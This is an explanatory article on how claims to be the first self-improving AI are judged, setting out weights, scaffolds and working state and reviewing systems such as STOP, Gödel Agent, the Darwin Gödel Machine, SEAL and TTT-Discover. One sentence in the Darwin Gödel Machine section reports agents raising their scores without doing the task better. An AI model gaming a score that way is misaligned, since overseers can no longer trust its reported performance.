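# Claims to Be the First Self-Improving AI: How They Are Evaluated and Why Definitions Matter

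## Background: the parts of an AI system and what a claim to be first asserts

Self-improving artificial intelligence is AI that helps change itself in a lasting way that makes it perform better. The idea is about sixty years old. Since the 1980s, researchers and companies have presented a series of systems as the first of their kind, including several in 2026. The Associated Press report *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) describes developers' current hope for models that find ways to improve themselves and build their successors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had just announced that Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's model research and development. "Leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, with people supervising. The models do not yet run the whole process alone.

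Claims to be the first AI system that improves itself are hard to judge without knowing what such a system consists of, because "itself" can refer to quite different parts of it.

### The parts of a coding assistant

A software developer using a coding assistant might type, "The login page crashes when a password contains a space. Fix it." The model at the centre of this program is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that computes which piece of text is likely to follow the text it is given. It writes a whole answer by repeating that step. The network's weights are the numbers inside it, often many billions, that determine its output for a given input.

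Training sets the weights. A training program gives the network examples to predict, or tasks to attempt, and scores the results. After each batch, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. Fine-tuning continues this process on a model that already works, using a smaller and more specific body of material. In ordinary use no training takes place, so the weights stay the same from day to day unless someone installs a new model.

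A model on its own only produces text. It cannot open the file that contains the login page. For that the assistant needs other software around the model, and some written text as well:

- The prompt is the text that the model receives. It begins with standing instructions from the assistant's makers ("run the tests before you report success") and goes on to the developer's request.
- Tools are programs that the model can set in motion by writing a request in an agreed format: a file search, an editor, a test runner.
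- Memory is material that the assistant keeps from one task to the next, such as a note that this project stores its login code in an unusual folder.
- Control code ties the rest together. It assembles the prompt, sends it to the model, runs whatever tool the model's output asks for, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back, round after round, until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

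The scaffold is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour. Many engineers call it a "harness" instead. An agent is a model and its scaffold, which together can take actions over several steps.

How well the assistant fixes bugs depends on both the model and its scaffold. Without the test runner, the same model will return broken repairs that it would otherwise have caught. An engineer can therefore improve the assistant by adding a tool or rewriting the instructions, without changing the model's weights, or by training the model and leaving the scaffold as it was. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), which announced a new model for the company's coding agent Codex, describes work of both kinds. OpenAI's researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the new model's training run, and its engineers used Codex to adapt the harness, or scaffold, in which the model would work.

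### Weights, scaffold and working state

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, write this division down in a compact form. An agent is a pair,

A = (θ, Σ),

where θ (theta) is the weights of the model and Σ (sigma) is the scaffold. The scaffold has four parts,

Σ = (p, m, T, g),

with p for the prompts, m for memory and the rules for storing and retrieving it, T for the tools and the formats for calling them, and g for the remaining control logic, such as scheduling and safety limits. All of these can carry a time index, so that A₁ is the agent today and A₂ the agent after some change.

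The survey separates the pair from a temporary working state, X. While the assistant works on the login bug, X holds the files it has read so far, a half-finished plan, and the error message from the last test. X strongly influences what the agent does next, but Ren and colleagues do not count it as part of the agent because the control code normally discards it when the task ends.

Suppose the assistant's first repair fails, the error message goes into X, and the second repair works. The answer has improved but the agent has not, because if the same bug turns up tomorrow in another project, the assistant will start from the same θ and Σ and will probably make the same first mistake. Now suppose that before finishing, the assistant also writes "check how the form encodes spaces" in its memory file, and the control code loads this file at the start of every later task. The note is now part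 of Σ and remains after X is discarded, so tomorrow's agent differs from today's.

In the notation, a lasting change to (θ, Σ) alters the weights, giving (θ′, Σ), the scaffold, giving (θ, Σ′), or both. A change in X alone does not change the agent. The distinction between lasting and temporary changes is not always clear, because it depends on where a task ends. If a developer keeps one session open for three weeks, its working state lasts longer than many people's memory files. Still, for most systems it is clear enough whether a given change is lasting.

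A lasting change may not be an improvement. The note about spaces might be wrong, or it might distract the model in the many cases where spaces are irrelevant. Someone has to test the old and new agents on the same tasks before calling the new one improved.

### Improvement and recursive improvement

The classic statement of where this could lead is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He argued about the consequences of such a machine and did not explain how to build one. He also wrote that the machine might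 design a successor or might "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment, and he did not choose between the two. Both ideas still appear in discussions of self-improving AI.

Good's argument requires recursive self-improvement, in which a machine's ability to make improvements also grows and the improved machine uses that greater ability in the next round. Suppose the coding assistant fixes 40 of 100 test bugs, then writes itself a better file search and fixes 50. That is self-improvement. The next day it rewrites its own instructions and fixes 55. These two increases alone don't show recursion, since the 40-bug version might have written the new instructions just as easily. Testing for recursion would require giving the old and new versions the same starting agent to work on and checking whether the new version improves it more.

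Some developers think that a coding agent that gets better at coding almost automatically gets better at improving itself. In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, which describes an agent that edits its own Python code, Sakana AI argued that a higher score on coding tests means the agent has also become better at self-improvement, because self-improvement is a coding job. The argument has some merit, but fixing a fault in someone else's program is a different task from designing a better agent, and skill at one may carry over only partly to the other. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) describes a case where it seems to have carried over weakly at best. Weco AI's system, AIDE², produced better and better research agents, but without evidence that they were better improvers.

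People often confuse the two ideas in public discussion. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article DeepLearning.AI published in June 2026, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" spread rapidly on social media after Anthropic reported that Claude was writing 80 percent of its code. That number measures how much of the work a model does, not whether the resulting models are any better at building models. Many observers quoted or summarised in the article also pointed out that engineers were still organising, directing and evaluating the effort.

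### What "first" asserts

A priority claim is a claim to have discovered or built something before anyone else. Let D stand for a description, for instance "self-improving AI". Then "X is the first D" is true if two conditions hold:

1. X satisfies D.
2. Nothing earlier than X satisfies D.

So the claim can be false in two ways. X may not be a D, for example if a company called its product self-improving but its engineers had made all the changes. Or X may be a D, but an earlier D exists.

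Both conditions depend on D. Making D stricter rules out more earlier systems but also makes it harder for X to qualify, and loosening D has the opposite effects. The claim must use the same version of D for both conditions, rather than a loose one to include X and a strict one to exclude its predecessors. Authors can easily make this mistake by accident, since they tend to address the first condition when describing their system and the second when discussing related work.

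Whether a system is the first self-improving AI can depend on how "self-improving" is defined. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) presents an agent that edits its own code and compares it with an earlier system, ADAS, in which a "meta-agent" rewrites a separate "target agent". The paper argues that ADAS is not self-improving because the meta-agent improves the target agent and not itself. A defender of ADAS could answer that the two agents form one system, which improves part of itself. The two sides could agree on how ADAS works and still disagree about whether it is an earlier self-improving system, because they draw the boundary of "itself" in different places.

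Even a single survey can use different definitions of self-improvement. Ren and colleagues classify Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as a learning system, not a self-improving one, because it used feedback on its performance to change its later play but its learning algorithm stayed fixed. The survey's later formal definition, written for agents built on large models, covers an agent whose own experience feeds an external training procedure, even if that procedure does not change. Samuel's program looks much more like a candidate under that definition.

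The two conditions also call for different kinds of evidence. The first concerns one system, which its makers can open to inspection. The second concerns everything built before it, so one counterexample refutes it and no literature search can fully prove it. Careful researchers therefore write "to our knowledge". The ASI-Evolve team, whose system uses AI to search for improvements in AI development, did so in a passage quoted by New Atlas. They also chose a narrow D, claiming the "first unified framework" to demonstrate AI-driven discovery across data, architectures and learning algorithms. A rival would have to match all of that. But fewer people care about such a precise claim, and the magazine's writer remarked that the sentence would mean "very little to a lot of people".

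### Systems that people have called first

Many systems and designs have been called the first self-improving AI, or something close to it. EURISKO, a program by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat, consisted of rules of thumb that could modify themselves, and Lenat described it in a 1983 paper. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed the subject, calls it "one of the first recursively self-improving systems". In the slides *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, Schmidhuber (2017) claimed the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI" for his own 1987 diploma thesis and described Good's 1965 remarks as informal. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI called GPT‑5.3‑Codex "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". On 28 May the start-up Hexo Labs released SIA as "the world's first agent that teaches itself". Less than seven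 weeks later Weco AI claimed the first evidence of recursive self-improvement in the title of its AIDE² announcement.

These claims contradict each other less than one would expect. A claim to be "one of the first" can remain true even if an earlier system is found. Schmidhuber's claim is about a design, which can be first even without a working program. Weco's is about evidence, so earlier systems may have improved themselves recursively without anyone measuring it properly. OpenAI compared GPT‑5.3‑Codex only with its own other models. Only Hexo Labs' claim compares its system with every agent in the world.

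Such qualifications are easily lost when other people repeat the claim. Headless Mode's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, a web page about OpenAI's release, has a section headed "The First Self-Improving Model", which opens by calling GPT‑5.3‑Codex "the first model instrumental in creating itself". This omits OpenAI's word "our", which limited the claim to the company's own products. The heading also replaces "instrumental in creating", which is compatible with engineers having directed the work, with "self-improving". These two small changes turn a modest claim about OpenAI's product line into a claim about the whole history of the field, including the work of Lenat and Schmidhuber.

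## Systems that rewrite their prompts, memory or code while the model stays fixed

Many systems called self-improving never change the model's weights, θ. They change only the scaffold around the model, from Σ to Σ′. Ren and colleagues note that such edits are usually faster than weight updates and easier to reverse, since restoring the earlier prompt or code restores the earlier agent. People dispute whether an agent that edits only its scaffold has improved itself, and the answer depends partly on how deeply the edits change the scaffold.

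### From a changed setting to a rewritten program

Scaffold edits range from slight to drastic:

| Edit | What changes | Usual signal for the change | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed setting | A number, such as how often the agent retries | Score on test tasks | A new value in a configuration file |
| Stored note | The memory | Success or failure of a finished task | A piece of text that the control code can load later |
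| Optimised prompt | The standing instructions | Scores on a batch of tasks, often with written criticism | New instructions for every later task |
| New tool | The programs that the model can call | Error messages, or a task that the existing tools could not handle | A program and a description of how to call it |
| Rewritten control code | The program that runs the agent | Benchmark scores and logs of failed attempts | A new version of the agent's program |

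A system that changes only its settings has the weakest claim to self-improvement. In *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, Li, Li and Li (2026) examine AI systems that redesign themselves. They consider a new retry count or a new schedule for temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, weak evidence of self-redesign because the system only picks values from a range that people have defined. They give more weight to a new editing tool because it changes how the agent does its tasks.

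*ReasoningBank* (2025) describes a system that distils general strategies from both its successes and its failures and stores them in memory. For the login repair, a log would list the files the assistant opened, while a distilled strategy might be "reproduce the crash before editing anything", which also helps with bugs unrelated to passwords. In the experiments, the stored strategies improved results and reduced redundant exploration. Memory can also make an agent worse. Ren and colleagues warn that without good rules for updating and deleting entries, outdated facts stay in the store and irrelevant entries crowd out useful ones.

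*GEPA* (2025) presents an optimiser that revises prompts using written criticism. It runs a system on some tasks, and a language model reads the record of each run, including the tool calls and their output, and explains what went wrong. The model then proposes a revised prompt, which GEPA tests. GEPA draws on a Pareto frontier, the candidates that no other candidate beats on every task, so a prompt that does well on a few unusual tasks can contribute to the next version even if it doesn't have the best average. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, GEPA beat the leading prompt optimiser of the time, MIPROv2, by 12 percent in accuracy.

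An agent can use its own mistakes to create or improve tools. Ren and colleagues describe Voyager, an agent for the video game Minecraft, which writes a small program, runs it, and uses any error messages to revise it until a check confirms that the program works. Another system, DRAFT, rewrites a tool's documentation rather than its code, because many failures occur when the documentation doesn't match what the tool does.

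Rewriting control code changes a system more deeply than rewriting its prompts or memory, because the code can include the procedure the system uses to edit itself. An agent that rewrites its own program may therefore also change how it makes later edits.

### STOP and Gödel Agent

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short "improver". This is a program that takes some other program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a program, they could give it its own code to improve:

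Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

Here L is the language model, which stays fixed, and Iₜ is the improver after t rounds. The function û scores an improver by the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of practice tasks.

With GPT-4 as the model, average results on a difficult pattern-finding problem improved over the first few rounds. GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use established search methods such as simulated annealing, which accepts some worse solutions early on to find better ones later. One of the rewritten improvers also beat the original on five tasks not used in its development. The score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 percent on 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 percent on an assignment problem. The same procedure made average results worse with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Zelikman and colleagues wrote that their method is "not full recursive self-improvement"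 because the language model itself does not change.

STOP edits an improver and uses it on other programs, whereas *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lets one agent rewrite its own program while it runs, including the part that solves tasks and the part that decides how to revise the program. Using GPT-3.5, the agent scored 64.2 percent on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in several languages, compared with 28.0 percent for prompting the model to reason step by step and 53.4 percent for the search method of ADAS. In 100 trials on these problems, however, performance dropped temporarily in 92, and 14 ended with a worse agent than they started with.

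### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from a theoretical design by Schmidhuber, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are not feasible for practical AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their first agent was deliberately simple. It consisted of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, a command line and an editor that could only display or overwrite whole files. From there, the system repeated the same cycle:

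1. An archive stores the working agents produced so far, with their scores. At the start it contains only the first agent.
2. A selection rule picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed, together with the parent's code and the test results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up like a request to a software engineer.
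4. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
5. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set, and on SWE-bench the most promising agents face 200 tasks in all.
6. The child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase. Otherwise the system discards it.

The selection rule gives each agent a weight, and the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to it:

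w = s · h, with s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) and h = 1 / (1 + n).

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5 with no children and 0.1 with four. An agent that solves 20 percent of the tasks and has no children has a weight of about 0.05, so it is about half as likely to become a parent as the stronger agent with four children.

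A new agent can enter the archive without outperforming its parent, whereas most such systems accept an edit only if it passes a quality test. This difference mattered because the best agent on SWE-bench came from a lineage in which the score fell twice.

Zhang and colleagues ran the cycle for 80 iterations, producing one new agent in each. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents resolve real problem reports from open-source Python projects, the score rose from 20 to 50 percent. On the whole of Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The best agent scored higher, at 38 percent, on the smaller set of Polyglot tasks that guided the search, so some of its gain was probably specific to those tasks. The SWE-bench figures may also be somewhat inflated, because they come from tasks that guided the search. In a separate experiment with a different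 goal, some agents raised their score without doing the task any better.

The successful edits were practical. Later agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage. They retried when a repair was empty, summarised the conversation when it grew too long, and wrote several repairs so that another model could choose the best. Details of the code mattered a great deal. Two agents received a more precise editing tool, but one scored 23.3 percent and the other 40.5 percent.

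### What the ablations show

Zhang and colleagues ran ablations, which remove a component of a system to see how much the result depends on it. They first removed what they call open-ended exploration. The archive then kept only the latest working agent, and every edit built on it, so one bad edit held back everything that followed. This version reached 23 percent on SWE-bench, barely above the starting point. Another version kept the whole archive but always chose the best agent as the parent, to imitate SICA, the self-editing agent of *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. It reached 39.7 percent. Most of the archive's benefit therefore came from being able to return to a good agent after a failed edit. Allowing weaker agents to be chosen as parents added about ten points more.

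The other main ablation removed self-improvement by having the first agent make all the edits, while the archive worked as before. Its descendants could become better at fixing bugs, but they never edited anything in the archive. This run reached 39 percent, so an unchanging editor was enough for 19 of the 30 points that the full system gained. The other 11 appeared only when improved agents did the editing.

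Those 11 points are the best evidence in the study for recursive self-improvement. They also quantify the disagreement over ADAS, because this ablation copies its fixed meta-agent. Letting the editor improve made a substantial difference, but most of the progress did not require it. The share of new agents that could still edit code was also higher in the full run, at 51.3 percent, than with the fixed editor, at 32.5 percent.

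The comparison has two weaknesses. The full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and each of the two main ablations about $10,000, so the full system also used more computation. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system gave similar scores, so it is hard to know how much a second SWE-bench run would have differed.

The models' weights stayed fixed, as did the outer loop that maintained the archive and selected parents. Zhang and colleagues left changes to either for later work because of the computing required. Hyperagents, a later system, makes the modification procedure itself editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

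### Whether scaffold edits count as self-improvement

The main argument for counting these systems as self-improving is that the scaffold determines much of what an agent can do. *StarHarness* (2026) reports a scaffold that its developers evolved with the model GPT‑5.4 and then ran, unchanged, with other models. On ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations tasks, it raised the score of the small model GPT‑5.4-mini from 33.1 to 79.4 percent, well above the 50.8 percent that the newer GPT‑5.5 scored with its ordinary scaffold. In *Self-Harness* (2026), scaffold edits raised scores for all nine combinations of model and benchmark, including on tasks that had not supplied the evidence for the edits.

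Li and colleagues accept this argument. Their four criteria for recursive self-design do not require a system to rewrite its weights, as long as the new scaffold materially changes how the agent uses its model.

Critics can reply that the frozen model limits the gains. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) examined the sources of improvement when a small model works in an evolving scaffold. The average score rose by 0.133 on held-out tasks, which had not been used to edit the scaffold or choose between versions. This was mainly because the agent finished more often. On the development tasks, the share of attempts that delivered a plan rose from 59 to 88 percent. On held-out tasks where the agent delivered a plan both with and without the scaffold, the score rose by only 0.022, so the scaffold had hardly improved the agent's planning.

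*Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) reports a larger improvement. An evolved scaffold raised a Qwen model's score from 29.2 to 78.0 percent, but the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93.6 percent in the same scaffold. The 15.6-point difference must therefore come from the models.

Strong models may also have less to gain. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several studies in which the strongest models benefited less from a better scaffold than weaker or mid-range ones did. But this limit seems to affect solving tasks more than proposing edits. According to the survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), models above a basic level of competence propose prompt and skill edits about as well as the most advanced models do, because finding a fault in a log is easier than doing the whole task.

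Another objection is that many of the edits are ordinary software engineering. A competent programmer would add a better editor and retries to such a bare agent, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. After 80 iterations, the system roughly matched OpenHands, an agent designed by people, which scored 51.0 percent on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, also with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Gödel Agent's largest gains were of a similar kind. When Yin and colleagues lifted the restrictions on it, its MGSM score rose to 90.6 percent, mainly because it began calling stronger models such as GPT‑4o. On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, it replaced its language-model method with a conventional search program and solved every puzzle. Both changes were sensible, but neither made the underlying model, GPT‑3.5, better at arithmetic.

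An improvement does not have to be new, so this objection is weaker than it looks. An agent that writes itself a better editing tool and then solves more tasks has improved, even if programmers have used such tools for decades. The objection does count against any suggestion that the system discovered a better kind of agent than people could build.

### Evidence from other models and benchmarks

Running a finished scaffold with a different model, or on a different benchmark, helps to show whether the edits were improvements in general or only suited the conditions of the original experiment. Zhang and colleagues did both. Among newer work, *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports a test of the same kind with a scaffold evolved on GPT‑5.4. The scores in these transfer tests vary widely:

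| Scaffold and benchmark | Model during development | Model in the transfer test | Score with starting scaffold | Score with evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
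| Zhang and colleagues, Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| *StarHarness*, ITBench | GPT‑5.4 | Qwen3.5-27B | 25.6% | 70.0% |
| *HarnessCompass*, all tasks | GPT‑5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 73.8% |

Sakana AI wrote that the Darwin Gödel Machine discovers "general agent design improvements rather than just model-specific tricks". The SWE-bench results support this, but on Polyglot almost none of the improvement carried over to the Claude models. In the Polyglot experiment, o3-mini solved the test tasks while Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agents. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the tasks instead, the best agent scored only 1.3 points higher than the first one. If self-improvement is a coding task, as Zhang and colleagues argue, this run should have done little to improve the system's ability to edit agents.

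Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2 percent and close to the 30.7 percent scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot. The best agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20 percent.

Later studies' results also differ on how well scaffolds transfer. *MemoHarness* (2026) tried one scaffold on six further models, and all of them improved, by between 3.8 and 23.3 percentage points. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a scaffold built for one model lowered another's success rate by 12.2 points, and each model gained most from the scaffold built for it. The scaffolds' contents may explain some of this difference. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* finds that memory stores, automatic checks and modular control loops transfer far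 better than prompt wording, which often suits only one model.

Many scaffold gains are therefore real, in the sense that they survive a change of model or task. But a scaffold that people can move from one model to another looks like a separate piece of software, so critics could say that the software improved while the AI stayed the same. On that view, "itself" means only the model, and none of these systems improved itself. If "itself" means the whole agent, lasting improvements to the scaffold count as self-improvement.

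Their developers were fairly careful about what they claimed to be first at. Zelikman and colleagues claimed that STOP was the first use of language models for recursively self-improving code generation. Yin and colleagues claimed that Gödel Agent was the first self-referential agent based on a large language model, and Zhang and colleagues claimed that the Darwin Gödel Machine was the first self-improving system powered by such models with open-ended exploration. These claims could all be true, because each concerns a narrower feature than self-improvement. If a company now announces the first self-improving AI and its system only edits its scaffold, the company has to explain why these three systems are not prior art, meaning earlier public work that already had the features it claims as new.

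## Systems that update the model's weights

If "itself" means only the model, a system improves itself only when the model's weights, θ, change for the better. A language model outputs text, so it cannot change its weights directly, but in many systems it produces material that a training program uses to change them.

### From a model's output to a change in its weights

These systems repeat a cycle. The model produces something, such as answers, worked solutions, practice texts or scores. A filter or a reward selects the better part of it, and a training algorithm then shifts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce output like the selected part. In compact form,

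θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), s(t)),

where θ(t) is the weights after t rounds, s(t) is the signal from the model's own runs, and U is the training algorithm.

Every night, the coding assistant could attempt a thousand old bugs, several times each. A training program would then fine-tune the model on the repairs that pass a test suite. The model would supply most of s, because it writes the repairs, while people would write the tests, choose the bugs and design U. This division of labour is typical. Ren and colleagues describe the model's part as indirect, because its behaviour affects its later weights through the training data. An agent that edits its own scaffold, by contrast, makes the change itself.

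STaR (2022), an early example with language models, fine-tuned a model on its own written reasoning, keeping the reasoning that led to a correct answer. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also had the model score its own answers, which removes the need for an answer key. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues argue in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) that the model's current ability to evaluate answers limits how much it can gain from such methods. They instead had a model learn from outside material and decide how to turn that material into training data.

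### SEAL

Their system, SEAL, came out of MIT in June 2025. Its central idea is the self-edit, a piece of text in which the model specifies the data for its own next weight update and sometimes the training settings too. In the main experiment the model had to absorb facts from a short passage, in four steps:

1. The model reads a passage and a fixed instruction to list implications of it. The list is the self-edit, SE.
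2. A training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the list, giving new weights θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. GPT‑4.1 grades the answers against reference answers.
4. The model writes five self-edits for each passage. The system keeps the one whose copy scored best and fine-tunes the original model to write self-edits like it.

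Steps 2 and 4 both change weights. Step 2, the inner loop, puts the facts of one passage into a copy of the model. Step 4, the outer loop, teaches the model to write better self-edits in general. It uses a simple form of reinforcement learning, which is training that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The system generates new self-edits in every round because those that suited the last round's weights may not suit the current ones.

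Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, using 50 passages per round from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They then tested it on 200 other passages with 974 questions. The model learned each passage separately in one test and all 200 together in the other.

| Training material | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
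|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and implications written before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT‑4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and implications written after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely changed the score. When the model learned one passage at a time, adding implications it had written itself raised the score by 6.2 points, and the outer loop raised it by another 7.3. With 200 passages, the outer loop added only 2.8 points. In the single-passage test, SEAL's material beat GPT‑4.1's by less than a point, although GPT‑4.1 is a much larger model.

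The outer loop makes SEAL a small case of recursive self-improvement, because the model gets better at writing the material for its own updates and uses that skill in the next round. Returns diminished after two rounds.

A second experiment used puzzles from ARC, a benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In each self-edit, a small Llama model switched four kinds of data augmentation on or off (such as rotating or resizing the example grids), set the learning rate and the number of training passes, and chose which part of the text to train on. It produced five self-edits for each of eight test puzzles. After the outer loop, 72.5 percent of these 40 self-edits led to a correct solution, compared with 20 percent before it and none when the model saw the examples without any training. Settings that people had tuned by hand solved all eight puzzles. Zweiger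 and colleagues had picked puzzles that such tuning could solve, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to choose sensible training settings, but not that it finds better ones than people do.

People also wrote the instruction to list implications. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) instead had a newer model, Qwen3-8B, write its own instructions and choose some of the training settings. Its best result was 45.1 percent, from a version that started with four of the SEAL team's instructions as examples. The SEAL team's best instruction, "rewrite the passage in a few different ways", reached 50.3 percent under the same conditions. The model's proposals quickly became similar to one another. The training algorithm stayed fixed throughout.

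SEAL forgets some of what it learns. Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of passages, updated its weights after each one and retested it on all the earlier ones. Its accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually as the updates accumulated, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, but did not collapse completely. SEAL had no mechanism for preventing the loss. The method is also slow. Evaluating each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because it requires training and testing a whole copy of the model. One round required 750 such evaluations and took about six hours on two high-end graphics chips.

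### Training on a single problem

In test-time training, a model continues to train while it works on a problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applied this to open problems in mathematics and engineering where a program can score any proposed solution. A run of its system, TTT-Discover, takes 50 training steps on one problem and costs about $500. In each step, the model gpt-oss-120b makes 512 attempts, most of them starting from earlier solutions stored in an archive, and a training program updates the weights from the scores.

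Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score. A researcher looking for a record needs only one excellent solution, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues weight the attempts differently. An attempt with reward R receives the weight

w = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over attempts from the same starting point),

and training makes attempts with w above 1 more likely and the others less likely, apart from a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The number β sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. Suppose three attempts score 0, 1 and 2, and β is 2. Their weights are about 0.05, 0.35 and 2.60, so only the best one gains. A method that compares each attempt with the average would have left the middle one alone.

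TTT-Discover improved the best known bound for a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876, where lower is better. It also wrote a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip, that would have won a past competition to write the fastest one. Its kernel took 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry.

In ablations on the kernel task, the best kernel took 5,352 microseconds with neither weight updates nor the archive. Weight updates alone reduced this only to 5,274, while the archive alone, with a frozen model, reduced it to 2,061. Using both reduced it to 1,203. The archive is part of the scaffold, so on this task the weight updates helped mainly when combined with a scaffold that preserved good solutions. Each result comes from a single run, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that more tuning might have improved the weaker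 versions.

Another reason to doubt that TTT-Discover improves itself is that the trained weights have no further use once the algorithm returns the best solution it has found. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the trained model "merely a means towards this end". Its weights are therefore closer to the temporary working state, X, than to a lasting part of the agent. Someone could save them, but there is little reason to expect that training on one kernel would make the model better at other work.

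### Weight and scaffold updates compared

Weight and scaffold updates have different practical strengths:

| | Weight update | Scaffold update |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Trial runs plus training hardware | Trial runs and model calls |
| Speed | Takes effect after training, often hours later | Takes effect once the new text or code loads |
| Reversibility | Easy to undo whole, from a saved copy; hard to remove one lesson | Easy to undo whole or entry by entry |
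| Inspection | Numbers, which people judge mainly by testing the model | Text or code that people can read |
| Generality | Can affect everything the model does | Affects tasks for which the control code uses the new part |
| Risk to old skills | Catastrophic forgetting | Outdated or distracting entries, while the model's own skills remain |

The most direct evidence on computing requirements comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* They removed the weight updates from TTT-Discover and a similar system and gave the frozen model a memory of practical lessons from failed programs and ideas from successful ones. On three mathematical tasks with a small model, the memory version needed 83 to 85 percent less computation and about half the running time. It also found better solutions in every comparison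 with weight updates. Combining the methods gave worse results than memory alone on the two tasks where they tried it.

The lead in quality is less certain than the saving, because Liu and colleagues took the scores for weight updates from the original publications rather than rerunning the experiments, and some margins are tiny. On the Erdős problem with the larger model, the scores were 0.380862 against 0.380876. Still, the study makes it hard to argue that a system must change its weights to learn from experience.

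Scaffold updates can cost more than weight updates, because the trial runs can cost more than the training. TTT-Discover's $500 is a small fraction of the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000. The $500 was spent on a much narrower task, but the comparison shows that cost depends heavily on what a system has to test.

### Methods that change prompts and weights together

Several research groups have combined the two kinds of update. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, July 2024) introduced BetterTogether, which alternates between optimising prompts and fine-tuning weights to get the same language model "to teach itself". The method runs a program built on the model over a set of training questions and keeps the runs that end in a correct answer. It first selects some of these runs as worked examples for the prompts. Then it uses the improved prompts to generate more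 successful runs, fine-tunes the weights on them, and optimises the prompts again for the new weights.

Soylu and colleagues tested three models on three tasks, and some combination of prompt and weight updates gave the best result in seven of the nine cases. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 17.2 percent to 22.9 percent with fine-tuning alone, 33.8 percent with prompt updates alone and 37.6 percent with the full sequence of prompt and weight updates. Prompt updates alone beat fine-tuning alone wherever the study could compare them. A second round of fine-tuning could also do harm, lowering a Llama 3 model's score on school mathematics problems from 75.1 to 44.1 percent.

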